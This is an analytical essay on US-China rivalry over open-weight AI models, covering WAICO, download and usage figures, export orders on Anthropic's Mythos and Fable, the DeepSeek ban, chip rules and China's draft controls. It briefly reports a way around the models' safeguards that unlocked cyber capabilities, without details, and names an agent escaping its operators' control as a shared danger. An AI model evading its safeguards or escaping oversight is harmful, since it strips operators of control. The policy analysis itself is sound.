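The new organisation that Xi mentioned is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. An article in the Italian newspaper La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* ("China wants to dictate the rules of AI. Europe lags behind"), puts the number of founding members at 38 and reports that China was the first to ratify.

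SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. WAICO is supposed to help members build AI capacity, match countries that need technology with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI. As part of the matching work, it is supposed to encourage members to build open-source ecosystems together, which is much weaker than requiring anyone to release a model openly.

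Most of WAICO's members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the membership includes Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the original signatories, but warns Western readers against dismissing the organisation as theatre. At its first summit, in Beijing, Iran's representative asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power for all countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Governments that cannot build their own models and computing infrastructure have an obvious interest in a body that promises access to them.

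The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and argued for wide membership. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His remark bears on Kaul and colleagues' concern about who gets to shape a global good. WAICO gives its members a say in common rules and projects, but not in what DeepSeek or Alibaba puts into its next model.

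In November China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, citing the South China Morning Post, adds that people see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. The United States seems very unlikely to accept while Trump opposes anything he considers globalist regulation. SESEC also asks whether WAICO, whose members mostly have little AI capability of their own, will simply adopt Chinese standards.

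### Does the motive matter?

That doubt is part of a broader objection that China calls its models a gift to the world because giving them away serves China. Ng thinks releasing weights was a "brilliant move" because it spreads knowledge quickly among Chinese companies. He also thinks China gains abroad, because people who ask a model about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 will get an answer that reflects the values of the country it came from, and because companies that build their software on Chinese models make China part of their supply chain. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls the popularity of these models a rare opportunity to make the world dependent on Chinese technology.

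Openness also weakens American chip controls, as Shao and Graylin's own account shows. A Chinese company short of chips would struggle to serve customers around the world from its own data centres. If it publishes its model's weights, overseas cloud companies can run the model on their own chips and cover much of the cost. The company gains a worldwide reputation, and outside researchers help improve its work.

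The best reply is that a good can be shared whatever its supplier's motive. A householder who puts up a street light only to deter burglars from his house still lights the pavement for the neighbours. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them, but this commercial interest doesn't make the models less useful. A clinic in Kenya can likewise download and use a Chinese model even if its developer had mixed reasons for releasing it.

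This reply works well for models that are already out but is weaker for future ones, because a supplier who releases models out of self-interest will stop when its interests change. Schaefer says this could happen because each generation of models costs more to train, which makes charging for access more tempting, and because more capable models are more dangerous to release. A supplier's motives can also affect the models themselves. A developer that has to satisfy Chinese censors will train its model accordingly, and although users are free to retrain it, many will use it unchanged. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist whom Gardels quotes, answers that models everywhere reflect the sensitivities of the culture that made them. If so, the remedy is to have open models from many countries.

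Shao and Graylin write that Chinese openness "was not the result of some grand strategy" but grew out of private companies adapting to a shortage of hardware. Their account of the companies' incentives is plausible, though they offer no documents or testimony from the people who made the decisions. The shortage also can't be the whole explanation, since Meta released open models without facing one. Alibaba's changes to the Qwen licence give Shao and Graylin's account some support, because the changes look more like a business trying out different terms than one following a national order.

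The Chinese government, however, was calling for open-source AI in 2023, well before DeepSeek became famous. A diplomatic text is not an instruction to companies, but Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, writes in the same forum that companies interpret what officials say at the conference and may benefit from following it. Most likely, companies had commercial reasons to publish their weights, and the government encouraged them once it saw the diplomatic and industrial advantages.

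If that account is right, the companies are not carrying out a grand strategy, but foreign users still have little assurance about future releases. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor, notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open models, and says it is unclear whether the reason is safety or a wish to keep know-how at home. If Beijing did restrict access, foreign users would keep the models they had already downloaded but have to look elsewhere for better ones.

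## The case for competing with American open models

Foreign users who cannot count on future Chinese releases have a reason to want another supplier, and some American officials and analysts want the United States to be that supplier. They argue that the country whose models the world builds on gains customers and strong influence over technical standards, and that the United States is giving up these advantages by keeping its best models closed. Like Shao and Graylin, they want more open models, but it matters a great deal to them that the models are American.

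### How giving a model away could bring influence

*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an essay on the law and national security website Just Security, argues that the country whose open models others build on will collect the commercial returns and have lasting influence over security and standards. Most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely entirely on closed ones. They will adapt an open model to their own language and laws and build it into their software and public services.

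Suppose a health ministry chooses Alibaba's Qwen to summarise patient records. Its engineers fine-tune the model on local records, write instructions that suit it and test the results. When Alibaba releases a new Qwen, upgrading is less work than starting again with an American model, so the ministry will probably stay with Qwen. Local firms that want the ministry's contracts learn the same tools. If Alibaba has optimised the model for particular chips, the ministry has a reason to buy those chips. Once enough customers have built on Qwen, other software makers will support its formats, and Alibaba's design choices will become a de facto standard.

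Luong adds that wide use helps developers improve a model, which attracts more users. Luong also describes a second loop, in which factories and robots running cheap open models produce real-world data for training better ones. American chip controls do little about this loop because it depends on China's manufacturing base. American open models wouldn't do much either, since most of the loop takes place inside China.

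The weakest step in the argument is the claim that users come to depend on a model, because they can drop one open model for a better one. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that in August 2024, 44% of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on Meta's models, mainly Llama. By February 2026, Meta's share was 11% and Alibaba's Qwen had 69%. Alibaba could lose its position in the same way, which should encourage American strategists. But a position that a company can lose in eighteen months doesn't give its government much lasting power. To keep its influence, a country would have to keep releasing competitive models, at growing expense.

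Dependence on hardware is stronger than dependence on open models, because chips can't be downloaded. Hugging Face (2026) reports that most open models are optimised for Nvidia's chips, although Chinese developers increasingly support Chinese chips too. So for now, the ministry in the example might well run its Chinese model on American hardware. If Chinese chips become good and plentiful enough to export, the United States could lose customers for both its models and its chips.

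### Washington's version

The Trump administration adopted much of this reasoning in July 2025. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists independence and control over data as benefits of open models, and adds that rigorous academic research often needs access to a model's weights and training data. It also argues that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. The plan concludes, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values."

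The plan's measures to support open models are modest. It recommends a better financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics don't have to sign long contracts with the big cloud companies. It also calls for expanding a national programme that gives researchers access to computers, models and data, publishing a new research strategy, and helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. None of these measures pays a company to train and give away a frontier model, and the plan lets developers choose between open and closed release.

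In a later chapter on exports, the administration proposes selling allies the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) while "preventing our adversaries from free-riding on our innovation and investment". This fits awkwardly with the passage on open models, because anyone, including adversaries, can use a published model without paying. The two chapters are easier to reconcile if free models are meant to attract customers to the rest of the stack, since Washington can still decide who gets the chips. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, deals with the hardware part of the stack.

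Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticises the export plan on these grounds. The British institute argues that Washington sees other countries as a market where either the US or China will supply every layer of AI technology, and wants American AI to become "both the foundation and the garden walls" of the world's digital economy. A government that chose open models to avoid dependence may not want to buy the rest of the American package.

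In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2026), a paper for the research institute RAND, Daniels and Dohmen treat open models as a source of soft power, the ability to influence others by attraction rather than force. They want the US government to support an open-model ecosystem more strongly, recalibrate export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. A permissive licence should help a model spread, because users can build on the model without worrying that the developer will object to what they do with it, but the developer gives up most of its legal control over those users.

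Speaking to a House committee on 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent called for more American open models. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes him saying that Chinese models "distill from the US models, which is a polite scientific word for steal". He also argued that open models could stop the large closed laboratories from capturing their regulators. 劉 reports in *美財長貝森特籲加強發展開源AI模型* ("US Treasury Secretary Bessent urges more development of open-source AI models") that he predicted people would eventually stop using Chinese models if the United States developed more open models of its own.

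Releasing more open American models would not prevent distillation. A Chinese laboratory now has to learn from a closed American model's answers, but with an open model it would have the weights. Bessent's proposal works better as a way to win customers. If people choose Chinese models because they are cheap, capable and downloadable, an equally good American model would remove that advantage, but it would be more likely to split the market than to drive Chinese models out.

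### The letter from American industry

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Shao and Graylin cite. The administration was then considering a ban on Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the letter does not directly mention China. Microsoft later posted a version with more than 200 names, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

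The signatories compare open models to open-source software, which began as a challenge to companies' tight control over their code and now supports most of the internet. They write that American leadership will depend less on having the best model than on spreading AI through factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses. They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

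The letter is therefore mostly about the American economy. It supports the case for open models but offers little evidence that they bring influence abroad. Its signatories also disagree with Bessent about distillation. They call it a common and legitimate technique, and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying. Three days earlier, Bessent had threatened sanctions, saying that the administration supported open-source models but not "IP theft", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*.

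Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suspects that business interests explain much of the support, and not only at Nvidia. Replit, which sells a coding service built on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. OpenAI may fear government control over which models a company can offer. These motives do not make the letter wrong, but few depend on the models being American. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI*, reports that Huang has called Chinese open models "excellent" and wants Americans to embrace them. The longer list of signatories includes France's Mistral, Germany's SAP and Siemens, and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo.

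### How widely people use Chinese models

Several counts published in 2026 put Chinese models ahead. Hugging Face measured downloads from its own site. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent language models on Hugging Face and also looked at OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Fortune (2026) gives a later OpenRouter figure that includes closed models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examines which models scientists use in their papers.

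| What the source counted | Period or date | Share held by Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face (Hugging Face) | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% |
| Downloads of prominent language models from Hugging Face (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | About 56% |
| Tokens processed by leading open models on OpenRouter (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 72.7% |
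| Tokens processed by all models on OpenRouter (Fortune) | August 2026 | More than 60% |
| Uses of open-weight models in papers that rely on one model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | Published August 2026 | 60.5% |

American models had 36.5% of Hugging Face downloads in the same year, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. Lambert and Brand are not neutral, since they began collecting their data to support a campaign for American open models, and their organisation, Interconnects AI, signed the industry letter. But they publish their method and the list of models they track, and the other counts support the same conclusion.

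Lambert and Brand's data count any request for a model's files as a download, including requests by automated software. A company whose testing system fetches a small model 50 times a day adds 18,250 downloads in a year, while a bank that downloads a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. The data may omit copies that people get from other sites or use through a cloud company. The count therefore favours small models that developers fetch repeatedly, and it doesn't measure how much work a model does or whether anyone earns money from it.

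The Qwen family of models accounts for most of China's lead in open-model downloads. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American models had 723 million. Qwen alone had 942 million, and all other Chinese models together had about 208 million. Much of Qwen's total comes from small versions. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

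Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with those of similarly sized models at the same time after release. Two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size. DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. American companies can evidently attract users when they release a good large model.

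OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use because they count the tokens that models process. American models' share of its traffic fell from about 70% to about 30% in the year to August 2026, according to Fortune. In mid-July, Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens that American firms processed there. But OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or run DeepSeek on their own computers. The figures also measure volume rather than spending, so cheap models used for bulk work weigh heavily.

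Qwen made up nearly half of the open-weight choices in the research papers. Scientists may have different needs from companies, but they usually choose a model family deliberately when they build a study around it, so it is hard to attribute Qwen's lead merely to automated downloads.

These sources name few large American companies that use Chinese models. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, cites the telecom company AT&T, which has replaced closed models with open ones, some of them Chinese, for certain jobs. Open models handle about a quarter of AT&T's AI use, and the company expects that share to reach 80%. In 2025, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects described startups building on Qwen while larger companies hesitated. Replit has tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, and Replit's president told Forlini that the model was "pretty exceptional" at design.

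This evidence supports the claim that developers build on China's open models more than on any other country's, but it doesn't establish that this gives China influence. Just Security concedes that downloads alone do not translate into products, revenue or use by companies, but still infers that Chinese models increasingly provide the standards for AI. None of these analyses offers better evidence, such as another country adopting a standard because of Qwen, or a government changing a policy to keep its access to Chinese models.

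### The same releases for different reasons

For Shao and Graylin, a Kenyan clinic that downloads a good model is a success whether the model is Chinese or American, while for Bessent the model has to be American. If American models took most of the market, a supporter of the public-good view would still want Chinese developers to publish theirs, but someone who shares Bessent's view would be content for them to stop. That person would also have no reason to continue with openness if it stopped giving the United States an advantage.

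The two views can coexist as long as giving models away looks like a way to win. Hugging Face writes that Western demand for alternatives to Chinese models has made efforts such as GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and the non-profit OLMo more urgent. Users anywhere can download both countries' models, which makes them less dependent on either country.

Rivalry can overcome the free-rider problem. In the earlier example, neither neighbour would pay 150 alone for a street light worth 100 to each. Suppose building it would also raise one neighbour's status in the street, which he values at 60. He would now gain 10 by paying alone (100 + 60 − 150), so he builds it, and the other neighbour gets the light for free. Similarly, a country or company could gain enough influence from releasing an open model to make it worthwhile, even though others can use the model for free.

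Competition rewards developers for winning users, but not for everything that makes a model valuable to the world. A developer gains little influence from testing for dangers that would mostly affect people who never use its products, so competition could produce plenty of open models but too little work on their safety. The arrangement would also fail if either government tried to keep the other's models out of as many countries as possible, because users would then have to choose a side and the models would be less widely shared.

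### What China gains from American releases

The obvious objection is that China can download American models too. Hu Xijin, a Chinese commentator, made this point in a reply to Bessent on the news site ifeng in September 2026. He wrote that anyone, including China, can use an open-source model, and that a serious American push for open source would undermine the companies that depend on selling closed models. He saw Bessent's proposal more as a sign of anxiety than as a strategy. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that members of the administration also worried about China benefiting from shared American knowledge, even as its AI plan endorsed open models.

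Just Security replies that holding back American releases probably would not slow China, and would send the rest of the world to Chinese models. Chinese laboratories already have strong open models. On the two public rankings that Lambert and Brand use, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in late 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026. Those laboratories would learn relatively little from an American release that only matched their own, but everyone else would gain an alternative to Chinese models.

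The United States also keeps its advantage in chips, and Bessent told Congress that restricting other countries' access to advanced chips was very important. But Luong argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so this advantage may shrink as the models become more efficient.

Hu's point about business models is harder to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, would give away much of what they sell if they opened their models. The American plan includes no funding to replace that lost revenue. Without public money, the best American open models will probably come from companies that earn their profits elsewhere, or from closed laboratories that release models weaker than their flagships.

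Publishing a weaker model may be a reasonable compromise, since it could win users without revealing the newest techniques. But this works only while Chinese developers stay behind the American frontier. If their open models began to match it, the United States could compete for users only by publishing its most capable models, which are also the ones China would gain most from.

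## The case for restricting access to powerful models

Some officials and analysts in both Washington and Beijing think certain models should not be public at all, even though publishing its most capable models might win the United States users. They argue that nobody should give a rival or a criminal a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs a power grid or a hospital. In 2026, this worry led Washington to briefly restrict two American models and Beijing to draft export controls on Chinese ones. Both governments have also imposed or proposed restrictions that have more to do with economic rivalry or distrust of a foreign supplier, and these are easy to confuse with restrictions aimed at dangerous capabilities.

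### Why keep a model back?

Delaying the public release of a powerful model can give defenders time to repair their systems before attackers can use it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair weaknesses in their own systems, and later built a less capable version for the public, as Graham Webster of Stanford recounts in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Software makers need time to fix a flaw, and their customers need more time to install the fix. Defenders who get the model a few months early can use that time for both. If the developer publishes the weights on the first day, attackers get the model at the same time as defenders, and an attacker needs only one unrepaired system.

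Restricting access works only while the developer keeps the weights private, since nobody can recall an open model. In June 2026 Anthropic was able to switch off two closed models for every user. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Chinese scholars also worry that open models can't be recalled, and that regulators will lose track of the files once people have modified and shared them.

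China's Ministry of Commerce gave similar reasons in October for proposing export controls on AI. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's warning that non-state actors could obtain AI that writes and alters malicious code by itself and could attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. Some Chinese developers are worried too. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm", according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

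Webster doubts that a model's capability alone determines whether access should be restricted, because the danger also depends on who uses it. Anthropic's discoveries with Mythos required a skilled security team and a lot of computing power as well as a new model. It is unclear how many attackers have the skill, computing power and motive, and lack only a better open model. An engineer at Zhipu AI (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that few people could run China's largest models at a scale that would threaten the country, and that the United States, the one actor that could, already had stronger models.

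That is reassuring about today's largest models, but less so about future ones. Developers keep finding ways to run capable models on cheaper hardware, and more capable models can do more of the work that used to need an expert. Even a criminal group that couldn't threaten a whole country could close a hospital. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for a model that is much more capable than those people can already download, runs on hardware that criminals can afford, and helps attackers more quickly than defenders.

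### The American order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos or its public version, Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that the order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

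Accounts of the cause differ. Mayer Brown cites press reports that an American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full cyber capabilities. *Beijing Grapples with Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a Washington institute that favours tighter chip controls, says Anthropic released Fable without submitting it to a voluntary 30-day government test that President Trump introduced on 2 June. Both accounts may be true. If the safeguards did fail, the episode shows that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, although it lets the developer withdraw the model when something goes wrong.

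On 26 June the department allowed certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement. FDD reports that the department lifted all restrictions on both models after about three weeks of consultations.

The order relied on a new reading of the law. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Its letter to Anthropic treated API access as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was already considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the department did not clearly have it already.

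American export rules are weaker for published model weights, where this argument for restriction is strongest. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted weights that a developer had already published. Nobody enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. No general export rule therefore prevents an American company from publishing a frontier model, though the department could try to block publication with another letter.

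### DeepSeek in government offices

The Department of Homeland Security's order against DeepSeek is mainly about distrust of the supplier and would apply equally if DeepSeek's models were mediocre. The department signed it on 24 July and made it public on 19 October, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products, stop buying them, and get rid of other companies' tools built on DeepSeek. The department has no power over the military or the intelligence services, as AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) notes, but some of them already had their own restrictions.

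Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's online service. It says the company collects personal information when people open accounts, employees might type sensitive material into its apps, and Chinese law gives the Chinese government wide access to servers in China. These concerns would not apply to an agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own computers. The department also says the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. That concern would apply to the weights, but the research the department cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order still covers tools built on the weights. A government may reasonably be that cautious about its own systems, but the published reasons would be weak grounds for banning private companies from using the weights.

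China's Foreign Ministry replied that it opposed "the over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

### Chips, and whether controls rule out talks

The United States restricts China's access to computing power much more than its access to models. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could still rent them from a data centre in Malaysia, for example. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

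The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra needs at least eight H100s, so 750 could run about 90 copies of it. The threshold is high enough for ordinary business use but too low for training a frontier model or serving customers worldwide.

The rule also applies to chips already in place. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think chips sent there are more likely to reach unauthorised users. Officials will review applications case by case, so this isn't a complete ban, according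 to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

A shortage of chips already gives Chinese developers a reason to publish their models' weights. Limits on renting chips abroad probably strengthen that reason, which works against the goal of keeping powerful models closed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, think controls like these are compatible with safety talks. The case for combining them is that they address different problems. Chip controls aim to slow a rival's progress, while safety talks concern dangers that would remain whichever country was ahead, such as an agent that escapes its operators' control. A lead could also make caution easier, because the country ahead can spend a few months testing a model without being overtaken.

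The Shenzhen meeting in the autumn of 2026 gives this view some support, since it went ahead despite Beijing's draft controls on AI exports and Washington's new chip rule. Controls evidently don't prevent talks, but they may still make each side less willing to share what it knows about its own models' failures.

### Beijing's reported plans and its draft rule

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export controls on both closed and open models. FDD describes a plan that would require simple licences for less advanced models and control and monitor the most advanced ones more closely. Officials also considered making the leak or theft of AI technology a national-security offence. ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that the plans might cover only future models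 and might never take effect.

The best-known proposal for tiers of control came from a scholar, not from the ministry. In May, at a discussion held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels, which Cheung and Wang set out:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would file their releases with a regulator.
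- Frontier technology would go through a security assessment and face export controls.
- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, with limited exceptions under strict control.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. By late July, 玉渊谭天, the state broadcaster's social-media account, was explaining the logic of tiers to the public. This suggests official interest, but no government body had adopted Chen's scheme.

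The ministry took a formal step on 16 October, when it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that.
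- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max are above this line, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is below it.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or volume of use. The draft names no ranking, so a popular but fairly weak model could qualify.

The draft would ban exports of some technologies outright. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include certain AI tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and models trained on what China classes as "core data".

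But the ministry does not propose a general ban on open models. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences. Xinhua reports that these licences would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the developer declares them. The main change would be that the ministry learns about powerful models before their release and could later refuse licences, so the system would monitor open releases more than prevent them.

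The American order of June treated remote use of a closed model as an export, whereas the Chinese draft would control the transfer of weights but not access through an API or an app. The Chinese approach fits the argument about recall better, because a developer cannot undo a transfer of weights. It would still let foreigners use a restricted model remotely, so a great deal would depend on how well the developer screened those users.

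| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US licence requirement for Fable and Mythos | Cancelled after about three weeks |
| US removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | In force |
| US licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November, with 90 days for existing arrangements to comply |
| Chen Bing's three tiers for open models in China | A scholar's proposal |
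| Chinese licences and bans for 23 AI technologies | Draft; the public could comment until 15 November |
| Chinese registration before exporting those technologies | In force since 16 October |

The registration requirement is temporary and lets the ministry collect information while it finishes the list. It has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and completed open-source release and overseas licensing"), which relays a post by 玉渊谭天. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the additions to the list as a proposal.

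Some companies have become more cautious before the rule is final. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen without weights. They link these decisions to the draft, which is plausible for the cyber abilities, but Alibaba's motive is less clear. It had also withheld the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 earlier in the year, which Webster attributes to business reasons, and then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max.

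Webster also offers a reason for Beijing to wait. If Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones, as many in Silicon Valley believe, Americans will probably encounter any new danger first. Chinese officials could then block the next release or require specific safeguards. The plan's weakness is that officials must recognise the danger and decide what to do within those six months.

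### The distillation dispute

Distillation lets a laboratory train its own model on another model's answers without getting that model's weights. People who want to restrict powerful models therefore see a reason to control who may use closed models, as well as who may download open ones.

The dispute intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed world-class results. American officials accused the company of stealing intellectual property by distilling leading American models, and threatened an investigation and sanctions. The US government has made the same accusation against DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories.

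China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It said the Americans had no evidence or legal basis, and were ignoring the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and the fact that some Chinese models already led the world. The ministry called the threats "hegemonic behavior", promised to defend Chinese interests, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

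The ministry argues both that Chinese companies did not do this and that everyone does it. These arguments are compatible, but the second matters only if the first is wrong. The short interval is weak evidence either way, because a laboratory can collect answers from one American model while the next is still in development. Global Times cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train one of its own systems. But using an open model this way, as its licence allows, is different from breaching the terms of a closed service.

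Beijing has similar worries about its own models. According to FDD, the ministry's talks in July also covered harsher criminal penalties for people who try to distill Chinese models. The best evidence of how much of Kimi K3 came from American models would be the American laboratories' records of which accounts sent which requests. Outsiders can't tell unless the laboratories publish those records or a court examines them.

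### What restrictions cost, and what they can achieve

Restrictions most immediately hurt a country's own companies. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the legal-services firm Harvey among the American users of Chinese open models. A ban would force them to find replacements and repeat work they have already paid for. He suspects that part of the appeal is protecting American AI companies from cheaper competitors, as with tariffs on Chinese electric cars. The Straits Times, in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), expects restrictions on very large models to hamper Chinese laboratories too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, far above the draft's threshold.

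A government can limit these drawbacks by banning models only in its own offices, as the US government did with DeepSeek, or by restricting only the few models with clearly dangerous abilities. Banning every model from a rival country has the greatest drawbacks and the weakest safety justification, since most of those models are no more dangerous than domestic ones.

Restrictions also come too late for models that people have already downloaded. MacCarthy suggests requiring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. This would keep casual users from getting a dangerous model, but a determined group could still find a copy elsewhere. The difficulty of recalling copies is a strong objection to banning an existing open model, but a much weaker one to holding back a new model that nobody has downloaded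 yet.

Each country's restrictions also give the other a reason to impose its own. MacCarthy writes that American officials fear Chinese attackers will use American models, while Chinese leaders fear American attacks using the same models. By July, Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws allowed American surveillance. The ministry says its October draft targets no particular country, but Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats AI cyber capabilities as strategic assets.

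MacCarthy argues that after the June order, Washington will struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models when American ones "might vanish overnight". FDD supports controls but agrees that the sudden reversals damaged trust, and says they drove more American firms to Chinese models. It wants Washington and its allies to agree in advance on how they will share the most capable systems.

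Narrow rules should cause less suspicion than broad ones. A rule against publishing tools that write malicious code addresses a danger that both governments have described in similar terms. A limit on chips affects hospitals and car makers as much as hackers, so Beijing will see it as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy.

Even a narrow rule has limited effect if only one country adopts it. If an American laboratory holds back a dangerous model and a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally capable one six months later, defenders gain six months. That may be enough time to repair the most important systems, but a longer delay would require Chinese developers to hold back as well.

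## The case for limited technical cooperation between rivals

Neither government can order the other's developers to hold back a dangerous model, and neither wants to stop competing. Some American and Chinese specialists therefore propose that the two countries cooperate on a few shared dangers and compete on everything else. Their lists of dangers are similar and usually start with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The specialists disagree about whether the governments should make each other promises and what to do with open models.

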